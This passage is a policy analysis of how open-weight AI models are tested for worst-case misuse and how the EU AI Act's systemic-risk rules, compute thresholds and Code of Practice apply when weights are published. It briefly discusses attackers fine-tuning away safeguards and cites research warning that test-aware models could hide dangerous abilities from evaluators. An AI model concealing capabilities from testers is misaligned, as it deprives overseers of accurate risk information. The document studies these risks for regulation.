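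The reviewers chose the standards themselves, and one of them, Stephen Casper, also led the review that calls tampering tests necessary for judging the real-world risks of open-weight models. The count also doesn't measure how dangerous the 37 families are, and some may be too weak to need a worst-case test. Still, the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers already do this testing voluntarily and that a legal duty would only formalize existing practice.

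OpenAI's reassuring results on hacking also soon became outdated. None of the models in its study could complete an attack on the simulated network unaided. By 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was turning Firefox security fixes into working exploits in the experiment that Epoch AI describes. Developers can still use OpenAI's method, but they should not assume that its conclusion holds for current models.

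### From test results to a release decision

The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI covers how to decide whether a score is too high, a step that OpenAI kept private. In it, Tse and colleagues consider four dimensions. The deployment environment is where people use the model and who oversees them. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm. The enabling capability is what the model can do without added safeguards. For open weights, this means what a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning. Societal resilience is how well society can withstand the harm, for instance through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

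A model crosses the threshold when the dangers from the first three exceed what society can absorb. Publishing the weights raises the first two, so the framework sets a lower capability limit for open weights.

Under the resilience dimension, a model too dangerous to publish today may become acceptable once defences improve. Publishing weights can speed up those improvements by giving defenders a model they can adapt and run on their own machines. But downloaded weights also reach countries and organisations with poor defences, so a developer who judges resilience by the best-protected users will set the limit too high for everyone else.

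The decision places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm, and the developer may publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as access for vetted researchers or a staged release, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3. A red-zone model exceeds a risk threshold that the framework treats as unacceptable, and the developer suspends the release.

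Publication makes the biggest difference for models in the yellow zone. A host can manage a moderately dangerous model with identity checks and filters, but a publisher can't, so a model that is yellow as a service may not be safe as an unrestricted download.

Z.AI's reputation rests on open weights, so it has an interest in how strict such rules are, but the framework sets a stricter capability limit for open-weight models than for closed ones. However, it requires a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions instead of a separate test for each, which leaves developers so much discretion that two honest developers could put the same model in different zones.

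The framework's account of how open weights add to risk also leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators can no longer direct or stop. Tse and colleagues say they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. That is a fair reason to concentrate on misuse, for which the evidence is much stronger. But even if publication didn't make a loss of control more likely, it could make one harder to end, because nobody can switch off every copy. A regulator relying on this framework alone would have to cover that possibility separately.

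### Paying for the tests

Simulating a well-funded attacker in a test is expensive. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, so an attacker with $1 million could afford about a quarter of the original computation. A leading company can easily spend that much on a test, but a university or small firm might not be able to afford it.

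The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that each evaluation should tell the regulator something useful about the risk, and that its burden should be in proportion to what it reveals. If two tests are equally effective, the regulator should prefer the less burdensome one. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the article, lists computing, development work and disruption to infrastructure or deployment among the burdens in its summary, *Science Policy Forum Paper*. The idea is difficult to apply because researchers don't yet know how to tell when two evaluations are equally effective. Mougán and colleagues therefore want people who design evaluations to publish how effective and how burdensome each one is compared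 with the alternatives.

By this standard, testing the model as shipped isn't worthwhile for published weights, however cheap it is, because it doesn't measure the risk in question. A full simulation of a million-dollar attack would be excessive for a model that remains nearly harmless without its refusals. It would be sensible for testers to remove the refusals first, which is fairly cheap, and stop if the model still scores far below the limit. Only models that score close to the limit would need specialist training and a longer outside review. Tse and colleagues similarly reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier and allow simplified tests for those well below it.

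### When testers miss an ability

A worst-case evaluation can still underestimate a model if the testers fail to draw out everything it can do. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons theirs may have fallen short. Their training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers have had better results with systems that divide a task among several copies of a model. They also didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, as an attacker might.

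The model itself may also distort test results. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that models' internal awareness of being in a test rather than in ordinary use scales predictably with their size. They warn that a model with this awareness could conceal dangerous abilities from its testers. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily underperform on it. Fine-tuning probably helps reveal hidden abilities, since it directly rewards the model for doing the dangerous task well, but testers can't be sure that it reveals all of them.

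Even well-resourced testers now struggle to reach a confident answer. Zhang notes that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. A publisher with the same doubt would also have to allow for elicitation methods not yet invented, because people will be able to apply them to weights that are already published.

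Any limit for published weights therefore needs a margin for error. Each extra elicitation method OpenAI tried on its hacking model added at most four percentage points, and the statistical uncertainty on some of its tests was several points wide. Suppose the model in the invented example had completed 18% of the hazardous tasks without safeguards, just under the 20% limit. A regulator who passed the model would be assuming that no attacker would ever do slightly better than the testers.

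## When does the EU AI Act treat a model as carrying systemic risk?

OpenAI chose to run its worst-case tests on gpt-oss-120b, but the EU AI Act requires developers to test models it classifies as carrying systemic risk. The classification depends mainly on a model's capability, with training computation as a proxy. The written rules are almost the same for published models and models served through an interface, but they work differently in practice. The Act's measure of a model's reach works badly for downloads, and when the Commission has to classify a model by its own decision, the weights may already be public.

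### General-purpose models on the EU market

The systemic-risk class contains only general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a model can meet it whether or not its weights are published.

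Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video, and if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Developers typically use about that much to train a billion-parameter model on a large body of data. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, while an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10²³. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, though they don't bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

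The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists both programming interfaces and direct downloads as ways of doing this. A company that uploads weights to Hugging Face is therefore the provider, as it would be if it sold access, and the platform doesn't take over that role. Academics or hobbyists who publish weights outside any commercial activity may not count as providers, though few could afford to train a model near the systemic-risk threshold.

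Releasing a model in stages doesn't produce a second classification. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through everything the same provider later does to it. A developer that offers a model through an interface in March and publishes its weights in June still has one model, with the same systemic-risk status it had before the weights were published.

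Companies may not avoid the Act by keeping a model in-house either. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is out of scope.

### Systemic risk and the most advanced models

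Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model.

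This defines the class relative to the most advanced models. The Commission confirms that it has no fixed level of capability in mind and expects the required level to rise as models improve. That fits awkwardly with published weights, because a published model keeps its dangerous abilities after stronger models appear. Epoch AI also estimates that the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about four months. On a strict reading, a model that far behind doesn't match the most advanced ones, so nearly every open-weight model would fall outside the class. The Commission reads the definition more loosely, as covering models "amongst" the most advanced, but it doesn't specify how far behind a model can be.

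The Act's recitals do mention how a model is released. Recital 110, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, says systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and lists "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence them. The EU thus acknowledges that publishing weights can increase the risk. But recitals only guide how people read the articles, and the Article 51 test doesn't depend on either factor.

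Recital 111 could be more useful in practice because it allows thresholds to take into account how a developer will place the model on the market. The Commission has so far kept a single numerical threshold, but it could use this recital to argue for a lower one for open-weight models, or for one that accounts for what people can do with a model after removing its safeguards.

### Counting the computation

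Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. This threshold is a hundred times the indicative figure for a general-purpose model.

The case for using computation is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that computation also correlates with capabilities and risks, and that outsiders can verify it. They called it the most suitable metric then available for identifying models that need further scrutiny, but did not treat it as a measure of danger in itself.

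The European Commission accepts two ways of estimating the total. The first uses the model's size and the amount of text it learns from:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

The Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models are now "sparse", meaning they use only a small share of their parameters, called the "active" parameters, on each token. The Commission's general method is to count the operations performed in training, and inactive parameters add hardly any. For a sparse model, P should therefore be the number of active parameters.

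Suppose a sparse model has 49 billion active parameters and is trained on 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion, or about 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold. It would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. If the model had a trillion parameters in total and somebody mistakenly used that total in the formula, the estimate for 30 trillion tokens would be 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eighteen times the threshold.

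The second method estimates computation from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on H100 chips for gpt-oss-120b. With the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission uses in its H100 example, this comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even at full utilisation it would be 7.5 × 10²⁴, below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless OpenAI left out a large amount of computation that the Commission would count, the presumption doesn't cover gpt-oss-120b, the subject of the best-known worst-case study of an open-weight model.

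| Model | Basis of the estimate | Training computation | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million H100 hours at 50% utilisation | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| Sparse model, 49 billion active parameters | 30 trillion tokens (illustrative) | 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| Same sparse model | 40 trillion tokens (illustrative) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Llama 3 405B | Estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |

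The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives the figure for Meta's Llama 3 405B. The model is dense, so it would have crossed the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk after training on only about 4 trillion tokens.

Developers must also count computation outside the main training run, including fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, even examples they discarded. For the sparse model with 30 trillion tokens, generating about 12 trillion tokens of private synthetic data with a model of the same size would bring the total to the threshold. Testing and red-teaming don't count, which is sensible because a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less.

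The Commission lets developers' estimates be off by as much as 30%, so a developer could honestly estimate 8.8 × 10²⁴ when the true figure is 1.15 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. A developer can also plan to stop just below it.

### How a capable model can fall below the line

The formula treats a model's total and active parameters as the same number, but they differ in sparse models. Total parameters limit how much a model can store, while active parameters largely determine how much computation each training token requires. A sparse model can therefore store more than a dense model trained with the same computation. Better data and training methods also improve a model without adding to the computation count.

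Distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, can widen the gap further. A small model can gain some of the abilities of a parent model that took far more computation to train, but the European Commission doesn't require the developer to include the parent's computation in the small model's total.

These problems have led to criticism of the threshold itself. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) regards thresholds based on compute alone as a significant departure from the Act's original design, which was technology-neutral and regulated AI systems by their context of use. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* objects that an efficient model below the threshold can be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it.

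One alternative is to measure capability directly. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which outside experts wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes combining results from many existing benchmarks into a few capability scores. Regulators could then see which models are close to the frontier, however much computation they took. This would deal with sparse models much better. But regulators would get firm scores only after training, and developers could tune their models to the chosen benchmarks. Standard benchmarks also don't show what someone could do with altered weights.

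### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. Providers with a lower estimate must keep tracking total compute, including after release. The notice must contain the estimate and explain how the provider reached it.

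The Commission may therefore learn about a model months before release, perhaps before its developer has decided whether to publish the weights. Recital 112 calls this early notice especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because measures to ensure compliance may be harder to take after release, but the deadline is the same whether a developer publishes the weights or serves the model through an interface.

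The phrase "becomes known that it will be met" leaves some room for argument. *Training compute thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposed that developers notify when they commit the resources for the main run, and called for a clearer account of how certain they have to be. The Commission's guidelines come close to this timing, but they define certainty only as what a provider can "reasonably foresee".

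With its notification, a provider can argue that its model exceptionally carries no systemic risk and should stay out of the class, but the provider bears the burden of proof. The most natural argument is that the model is less capable than expected for the amount of computation used to train it, perhaps because a long training run went badly or produced an unusually narrow model. The Commission recommends supporting this with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, along with details of the model's design, data and expected use of tools.

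In paragraph 40 of its guidelines, the European Commission says that a provider's safeguards and other mitigations, whether in place or only planned, are not suitable grounds for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class. They count later, towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk. The invented model that completed 3% of hazardous tasks with its safeguards and 60% without them would be in the class if it had high-impact capabilities, whether its developer served it through an interface or published its weights.

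This rule does more than any other to keep the trigger the same for published and hosted models. Without it, a host with strong filters might persuade the Commission that its service was safe and leave the systemic-risk class, while a publisher of identical weights stayed in. Filters can also fail, and a host that left the class because of them could later switch them off or publish the weights. Hosts may still feel that the rule gives them too little credit.

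Filtering training data is a slightly harder case because it changes what the model knows, not just how it behaves. A developer might argue that the filtered model is less capable, and the Commission does invite information about how providers select their data. But this argument would probably fail for an otherwise strong model, because high-impact capabilities concern how advanced the model is overall, and the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* apparently left unrelated abilities unharmed.

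Submitting a rebuttal doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects it, the model has been in the systemic-risk class since it met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider receives the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. Publishing the weights of a model that had been available only through an interface might be such a change if the decision depended on limited access. Publication wouldn't change the facts behind a decision that depended only on poor benchmark results.

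### Designation below the threshold

Under the Act, the Commission can designate a capable model as carrying systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the first of these as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the computation used in training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission also considers the model's autonomy, its access to tools, and how many people use it.

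These criteria suit sparse models much better than the compute threshold does. Annex XIII's parameter criterion isn't limited to active parameters, so the trillion parameters that didn't affect the sparse model's compute estimate would count. The Commission can also consider evidence of what the model can do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this route exists for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold.

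The systemic-risk duties may not apply until after a model is released. A model just below the compute threshold doesn't trigger the compute-based notice, so the Commission may not learn of it until it is public. If the Commission then designates the model under Annex XIII, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. A company serving the model through an interface can still test it and restrict access at that point, but if the weights have been published, it is too late for any pre-release testing the duties might have required.

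The Act's wording arguably places a frontier-level sparse model in the systemic-risk class from the start, even if its training compute is below the threshold. Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, and the compute threshold is only one way to establish that a model has them. On that reading, Article 52 requires the model's provider to notify the European Commission. But the Commission has not yet adopted the benchmarks and other technical tools that would identify these capabilities. Until it does, it treats compute as the only trigger for notification, apart from a related rule for companies that heavily modify an existing systemic-risk model. A developer just below the threshold can therefore reasonably expect the Commission to make the first contact.

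The Commission could reduce this problem by watching planned releases and asking the scientific panel for early alerts. A provider that disagrees with a designation can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If people have already downloaded the model thousands of times, removing the designation would end the provider's duties but change little about the risk from those copies.

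### Registered users and downloads

Annex XIII also allows the Commission to consider a model's reach, whether or not the model is at the technical frontier. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion.

These measures suit models served through an interface, because the host knows its account holders and can usually tell which are businesses and where they are. Someone who downloads weights may never register with the developer. One download can serve a single hobbyist or an entire bank, and a company may download the same file many times. The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b therefore can't be converted into a number of EU business users.

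Annex XIII refers to a model that a provider has "made available" to 10,000 registered business users, and doesn't expressly require them to use it. A court would probably still look for something closer to actual use. Otherwise, the presumption could arguably cover every public model on a download platform with that many registered businesses in the EU, including models nobody had ever downloaded.

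Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) looked for a better measure in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They reject downloads as a proxy because downloads don't show how many people use a model in a given month, whether those people are in the EU, or when use has fallen. They propose that any company, however small, report each model's monthly users if it serves more than a set number of users through a chat application or an API. The regulator would add up the reports, so an open-weight model running on ten companies' servers would get one combined total.

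This would cover much of the ordinary use of open-weight models, including chat applications whose operators did not help develop the model. It would still be imprecise, since the same person may use several services. It would also depend on companies that may not be the "provider" under the Act, and the study leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

A user count would also miss people who run a model on their own machines. Röttger and colleagues deliberately exclude these users because they are unlikely to add much to a total in the millions. That makes sense for the harms they have in mind, such as a widely used chatbot with a political bias slowly influencing public opinion. It makes much less sense for weapons or hacking, where one group with a private copy could do great damage while adding almost nothing to the count. The Commission needs evidence about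 capability to decide which open-weight models are dangerous, because user counts measure popularity.

### Pressure to change the threshold

The 10²⁵ figure dates from 2023, and governments and experts have called for a new one. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, which lets it amend specified parts of a law without a full new legislative process. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to an update.

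The systemic-risk rules have not changed. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, still has the presumption at 10²⁵, and its *Article 52* page shows no change to notification, rebuttal or designation. No revised guidelines appear to have replaced those of July 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, adding a ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. Its explanation of the ban mentions open-source release as something to consider when judging how a provider should respond to people bypassing its safeguards. EU lawmakers were therefore willing to take the method of release into account for that ban, but they did not change the systemic-risk threshold.

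Raising the threshold alone would help with only half of the problem. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover Llama 3 405B, an ageing model whose provider might otherwise have to argue that it doesn't carry systemic risk. But the sparse model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the new threshold, ten times as many as it needs to reach the current one. The Commission would therefore have to find more of the capable open-weight models itself and designate them before their developers published the weights.

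## Do the EU's pre-release duties change when the weights are published?

Under EU law, the developer of a systemic-risk model must test it and keep its risks acceptable, whether the model is served through an interface or its weights are published. The law's exemption for open-source models covers documentation, not testing, and systemic-risk models can't use it. Most of the detail is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which has a single set of commitments for all systemic-risk models. Several of those commitments are harder to meet for a model that anyone can download, and one ends on the day the weights are published.

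### The open-source exemption

Article 53 of the AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) waives the first two, the documentation duties, for models under a free and open-source licence, but not the copyright policy or the training summary. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the Code's vice-chairs, reproduces the matching rule for companies that sign the Code. The rule drops the documentation measures for open-source models "unless the model is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

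A model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify, nor does one that makes some users buy a separate commercial licence. The developer also can't charge for the model itself, but may sell optional services if the free version is fully usable without them.

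Many open-weight models do not meet these conditions. Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the licence allows commercial use and further training, but anyone offering the model as a service needs a separate commercial licence. Under the Commission's interpretation, Mistral would therefore probably have to provide the full documentation even if the model carried no systemic risk.

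The exemption is based on the assumption that an open release already gives outsiders much of the information in the documents. That is reasonable for a model's architecture, but nobody can tell from a weights file whether the model is dangerous, for example whether it would help someone make a pathogen. Under Recital 104, openness is therefore not enough to excuse a systemic-risk model from the Act's obligations. Even if the exemption were extended to these models, the testing duties would remain, because they are in Article 55, which the exemption doesn't cover.

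### Article 55 and early notice

The AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing, marketing or using it
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
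- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties depends on how the provider releases the model. The article doesn't set a date for the evaluation, although recital 114 calls for it "in particular" before the model first goes on the market. The article also doesn't set a maximum level of risk or require the AI Office to approve a release.

Recital 112 calls for early notice of open-source releases but sets no waiting period. A developer that has met its other duties can notify the Commission and publish the weights a month later.

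The Code makes the timetable somewhat firmer. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to adopt a safety framework, a company-wide policy for managing systemic risks, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. They must give the AI Office the framework within five business days of adopting it, so the Office should have it about a week before release at the latest. But the framework describes how the company makes decisions in general and needn't contain test results for that model.

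### One code for both routes

Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a provider can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. The Code is the most detailed account of what the EU expects, though following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

The table applies the main measures to a systemic-risk model on each route.

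| Measure in the Code | Model served through an interface | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full risk assessment (1.2) | Complete it before the model first goes on the market | The same |
| Evaluations (3.2 and Appendix 3) | Match the skill of likely attackers, most of whom have only the interface | Match likely attackers who can also retrain the weights |
| Monitoring and outside evaluators (3.5) | Can study traffic; must arrange access for evaluators | Must rely largely on public information; the download itself can provide access |
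| Risk acceptance (4.1) | Leave a safety margin for filters that fail | Leave a safety margin for safeguards that users remove |
| Not proceeding (4.2) | Delay, restrict or withdraw the service | Delay or restrict publication; withdrawal doesn't reach existing copies |
| Safety mitigations (5.1) | Filters and account checks can count | Only safeguards that survive tampering can count for much |
| Security (Commitment 6) | Protect the weights from theft | Protect them until publication |
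| Model Report (Commitment 7) | Send it to the AI Office by the time of release | The same |

Only the security row reflects a rule specific to published weights. The other differences come from applying the same rules to different facts.

### What the tests must cover

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluators to at least match the ability of relevant attackers to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. It mentions techniques such as fine-tuning, better tools and more computation while the model is running. Anyone can fine-tune published weights, so a publisher that tested the model only with prompts would fall short of this standard in most misuse scenarios. The Code therefore in effect requires something close to a worst-case evaluation, although it does not use that term.

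A host can't limit its assessment to the filtered product either. For risk assessment, the Code's definition of "model" includes versions with few or no safeguards, and the evaluation team should have access to the least restricted version where appropriate. In the Model Report, the developer must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when the model is "fully elicited". The developer of the invented model would therefore have to disclose the model's scores with and without safeguards, however it released the model.

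Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to withstand "adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the developer releases the model. This is probably the most important sentence in the Code for open weights. A host can argue that its customers can't fine-tune the model and that its filters stop most jailbreaks, but a publisher can't make either argument and would struggle to claim that trained refusals are robust. Filtering the training data would be easier to defend as a safeguard. Samwald and colleagues also list staged access as a possible safeguard, including holding back the weights at first.

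The weak point is that the developer chooses the attacker. Testers must match the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios, so a developer that assumes amateurs will run a much easier test than one that assumes a laboratory with a million-dollar budget. The Code is far more specific about thieves, requiring security measures that defend at least against a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The drafters could have set a similar minimum for the people who download a model, which would make it harder for a publisher to pass by assuming a weak attacker.

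The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model, and it suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Developers are exempt if the model is no riskier than an earlier one, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk. That uncertainty matters more for a developer that publishes the weights, because it can't fix the copies already in use.

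Proportionality gives developers some flexibility. Samwald and colleagues want scrutiny to match the systemic risk at each point in a model's life, and they don't require developers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Smaller companies can also report in less detail. A developer could cite proportionality to argue for lighter tests of a model well below the frontier. But it also supports closer scrutiny just before the weights are published, because mistakes are much harder to correct afterwards.

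### Monitoring and reporting

After release, a signatory must keep gathering information about what its model can do and how people use it. Suggested methods include analysing logs, inviting users to report problems, and searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. A publisher can do most of this, but it can't see logs from copies that other people run privately. If it also runs the model in its own products, it must monitor those too.

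Publishing the weights makes it easier to meet the requirements for outside evaluation. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do so. They must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards, so a publisher that keeps an unrestricted internal version might still have to share it, although evaluators could make something similar from the public weights.

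Developers must deliver the Model Report, which contains the test results and the reasons for accepting the risk, by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify accepting the risk and describe any material changes to the risks in the field, but it doesn't have to include the full evaluation results.

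This flexibility does little harm with a hosted model because the AI Office can read the full report three weeks after launch and, if necessary, press for changes to the service. If the weights are published, people could have been downloading the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the report. Requiring the full report some time before publication would do more to put recital 112 into practice than early notification alone.

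### The security exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6, which covers theft and unauthorised access, ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. This is sensible because a thief gains nothing by stealing a public file. Until then, a developer that plans to publish has the same duty as one that doesn't. If a thief leaked the weights before the tests were finished, they would be public before the developer had decided whether to release them.

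A model is also exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights. Here too, a thief would gain little, since a more capable model is free to download. The exemption applies only to security, so the developer must still assess the model and report on it.

As open models improve, more closed models lose this protection. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones implies that the developer of a leading closed model could be free of the Code's security duties about four months after release. The developer would probably still guard the weights for commercial reasons. But a single model published anywhere in the world could end those duties for every weaker closed model, even if its publisher had never assessed its risks.

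The comparison gets harder when neither model is better at everything. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis for the preview version of Large 4:

| Test | Mistral Large 4 preview | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (downloadable) |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence index | 38 | 46 |
| Cybersecurity index | 50 | 56 |
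| CWE-Bench | 51% | 63% |
| DeepsecBench | 16% | 26% |
| CyberGym | 82% | 79% |

The three tests at the bottom make up the cybersecurity index. In CyberGym, the model reproduces a real software flaw and then fixes it. Large 4 is weaker overall and on cybersecurity as a whole, but it leads on this skill, which an attacker might want. The Code doesn't specify whether a lead on one test rules out the exemption. However, its measures are to be interpreted in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, which favours comparing each dangerous ability separately. A three-point lead on one benchmark would still be weak evidence that Large 4 is worth stealing.

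Another problem is that "model" in the Code normally means a general-purpose model *with systemic risk*, so on a literal reading the downloadable model in the comparison must also belong to that class. A strong sparse model below the compute threshold might not count unless the Commission had designated it. That would make little sense, because anyone could download it just as easily.

### Models no riskier than an earlier one

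Appendix 2 reduces the developer's work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for hacking. For each risk where the model qualifies, the developer can skip outside evaluation and needn't give independent evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates.

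The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model. It can assume this of its own models, or of a rival's if it has the weights and everything else a full assessment requires. Downloading the weights will often not be enough, since most publishers withhold the training data.

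The new model must then meet three conditions. It must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. It must not score higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must have no known difference in design, safeguards or possible uses that would materially increase the risk.

A developer that has assessed a model served behind strong filters might now want to publish the weights of an equally capable one. The benchmark scores match, but anyone who downloads the new model can remove its filters. If the earlier model was acceptable only because of its filters, the new one fails the condition on safeguards and needs an outside evaluation. A published model that passed its own assessment is a good reference for a hosted model with the same abilities. The conditions are therefore stricter for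 a developer moving from hosted to open weights than for one moving the other way.

More capable open models will make this exemption useful for more of the market. Once a developer has assessed a strong published model and found it acceptable, the developer can release other models up to about that level with less outside scrutiny. This avoids duplicated work if the original assessment was right, but later releases may repeat the mistake if it missed a dangerous ability. When a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. During those months, a developer that hosts its model could restrict it, but a model with published weights would already be in circulation.

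Minor increases could also add up. If each model in a series scores one point higher than the one before and becomes the reference for the next, the score will have risen ten points after ten releases, perhaps without any outside evaluation since the first. The Code partly guards against this by ruling out a model as a reference if there are other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable, but somebody has to notice those grounds. Wallace and colleagues recommended judging absolute risk for much the same reason. The AI Office could also require developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

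Models from before July 2025 qualify as references more easily, because they don't need to have gone through the full assessment. Llama 3 405B could qualify if its risks otherwise appear acceptable. This concession matters less each year, because few developers of frontier models will want to release a model no more capable than one from 2024.

### Mistral Large 4: the interface first, then the weights

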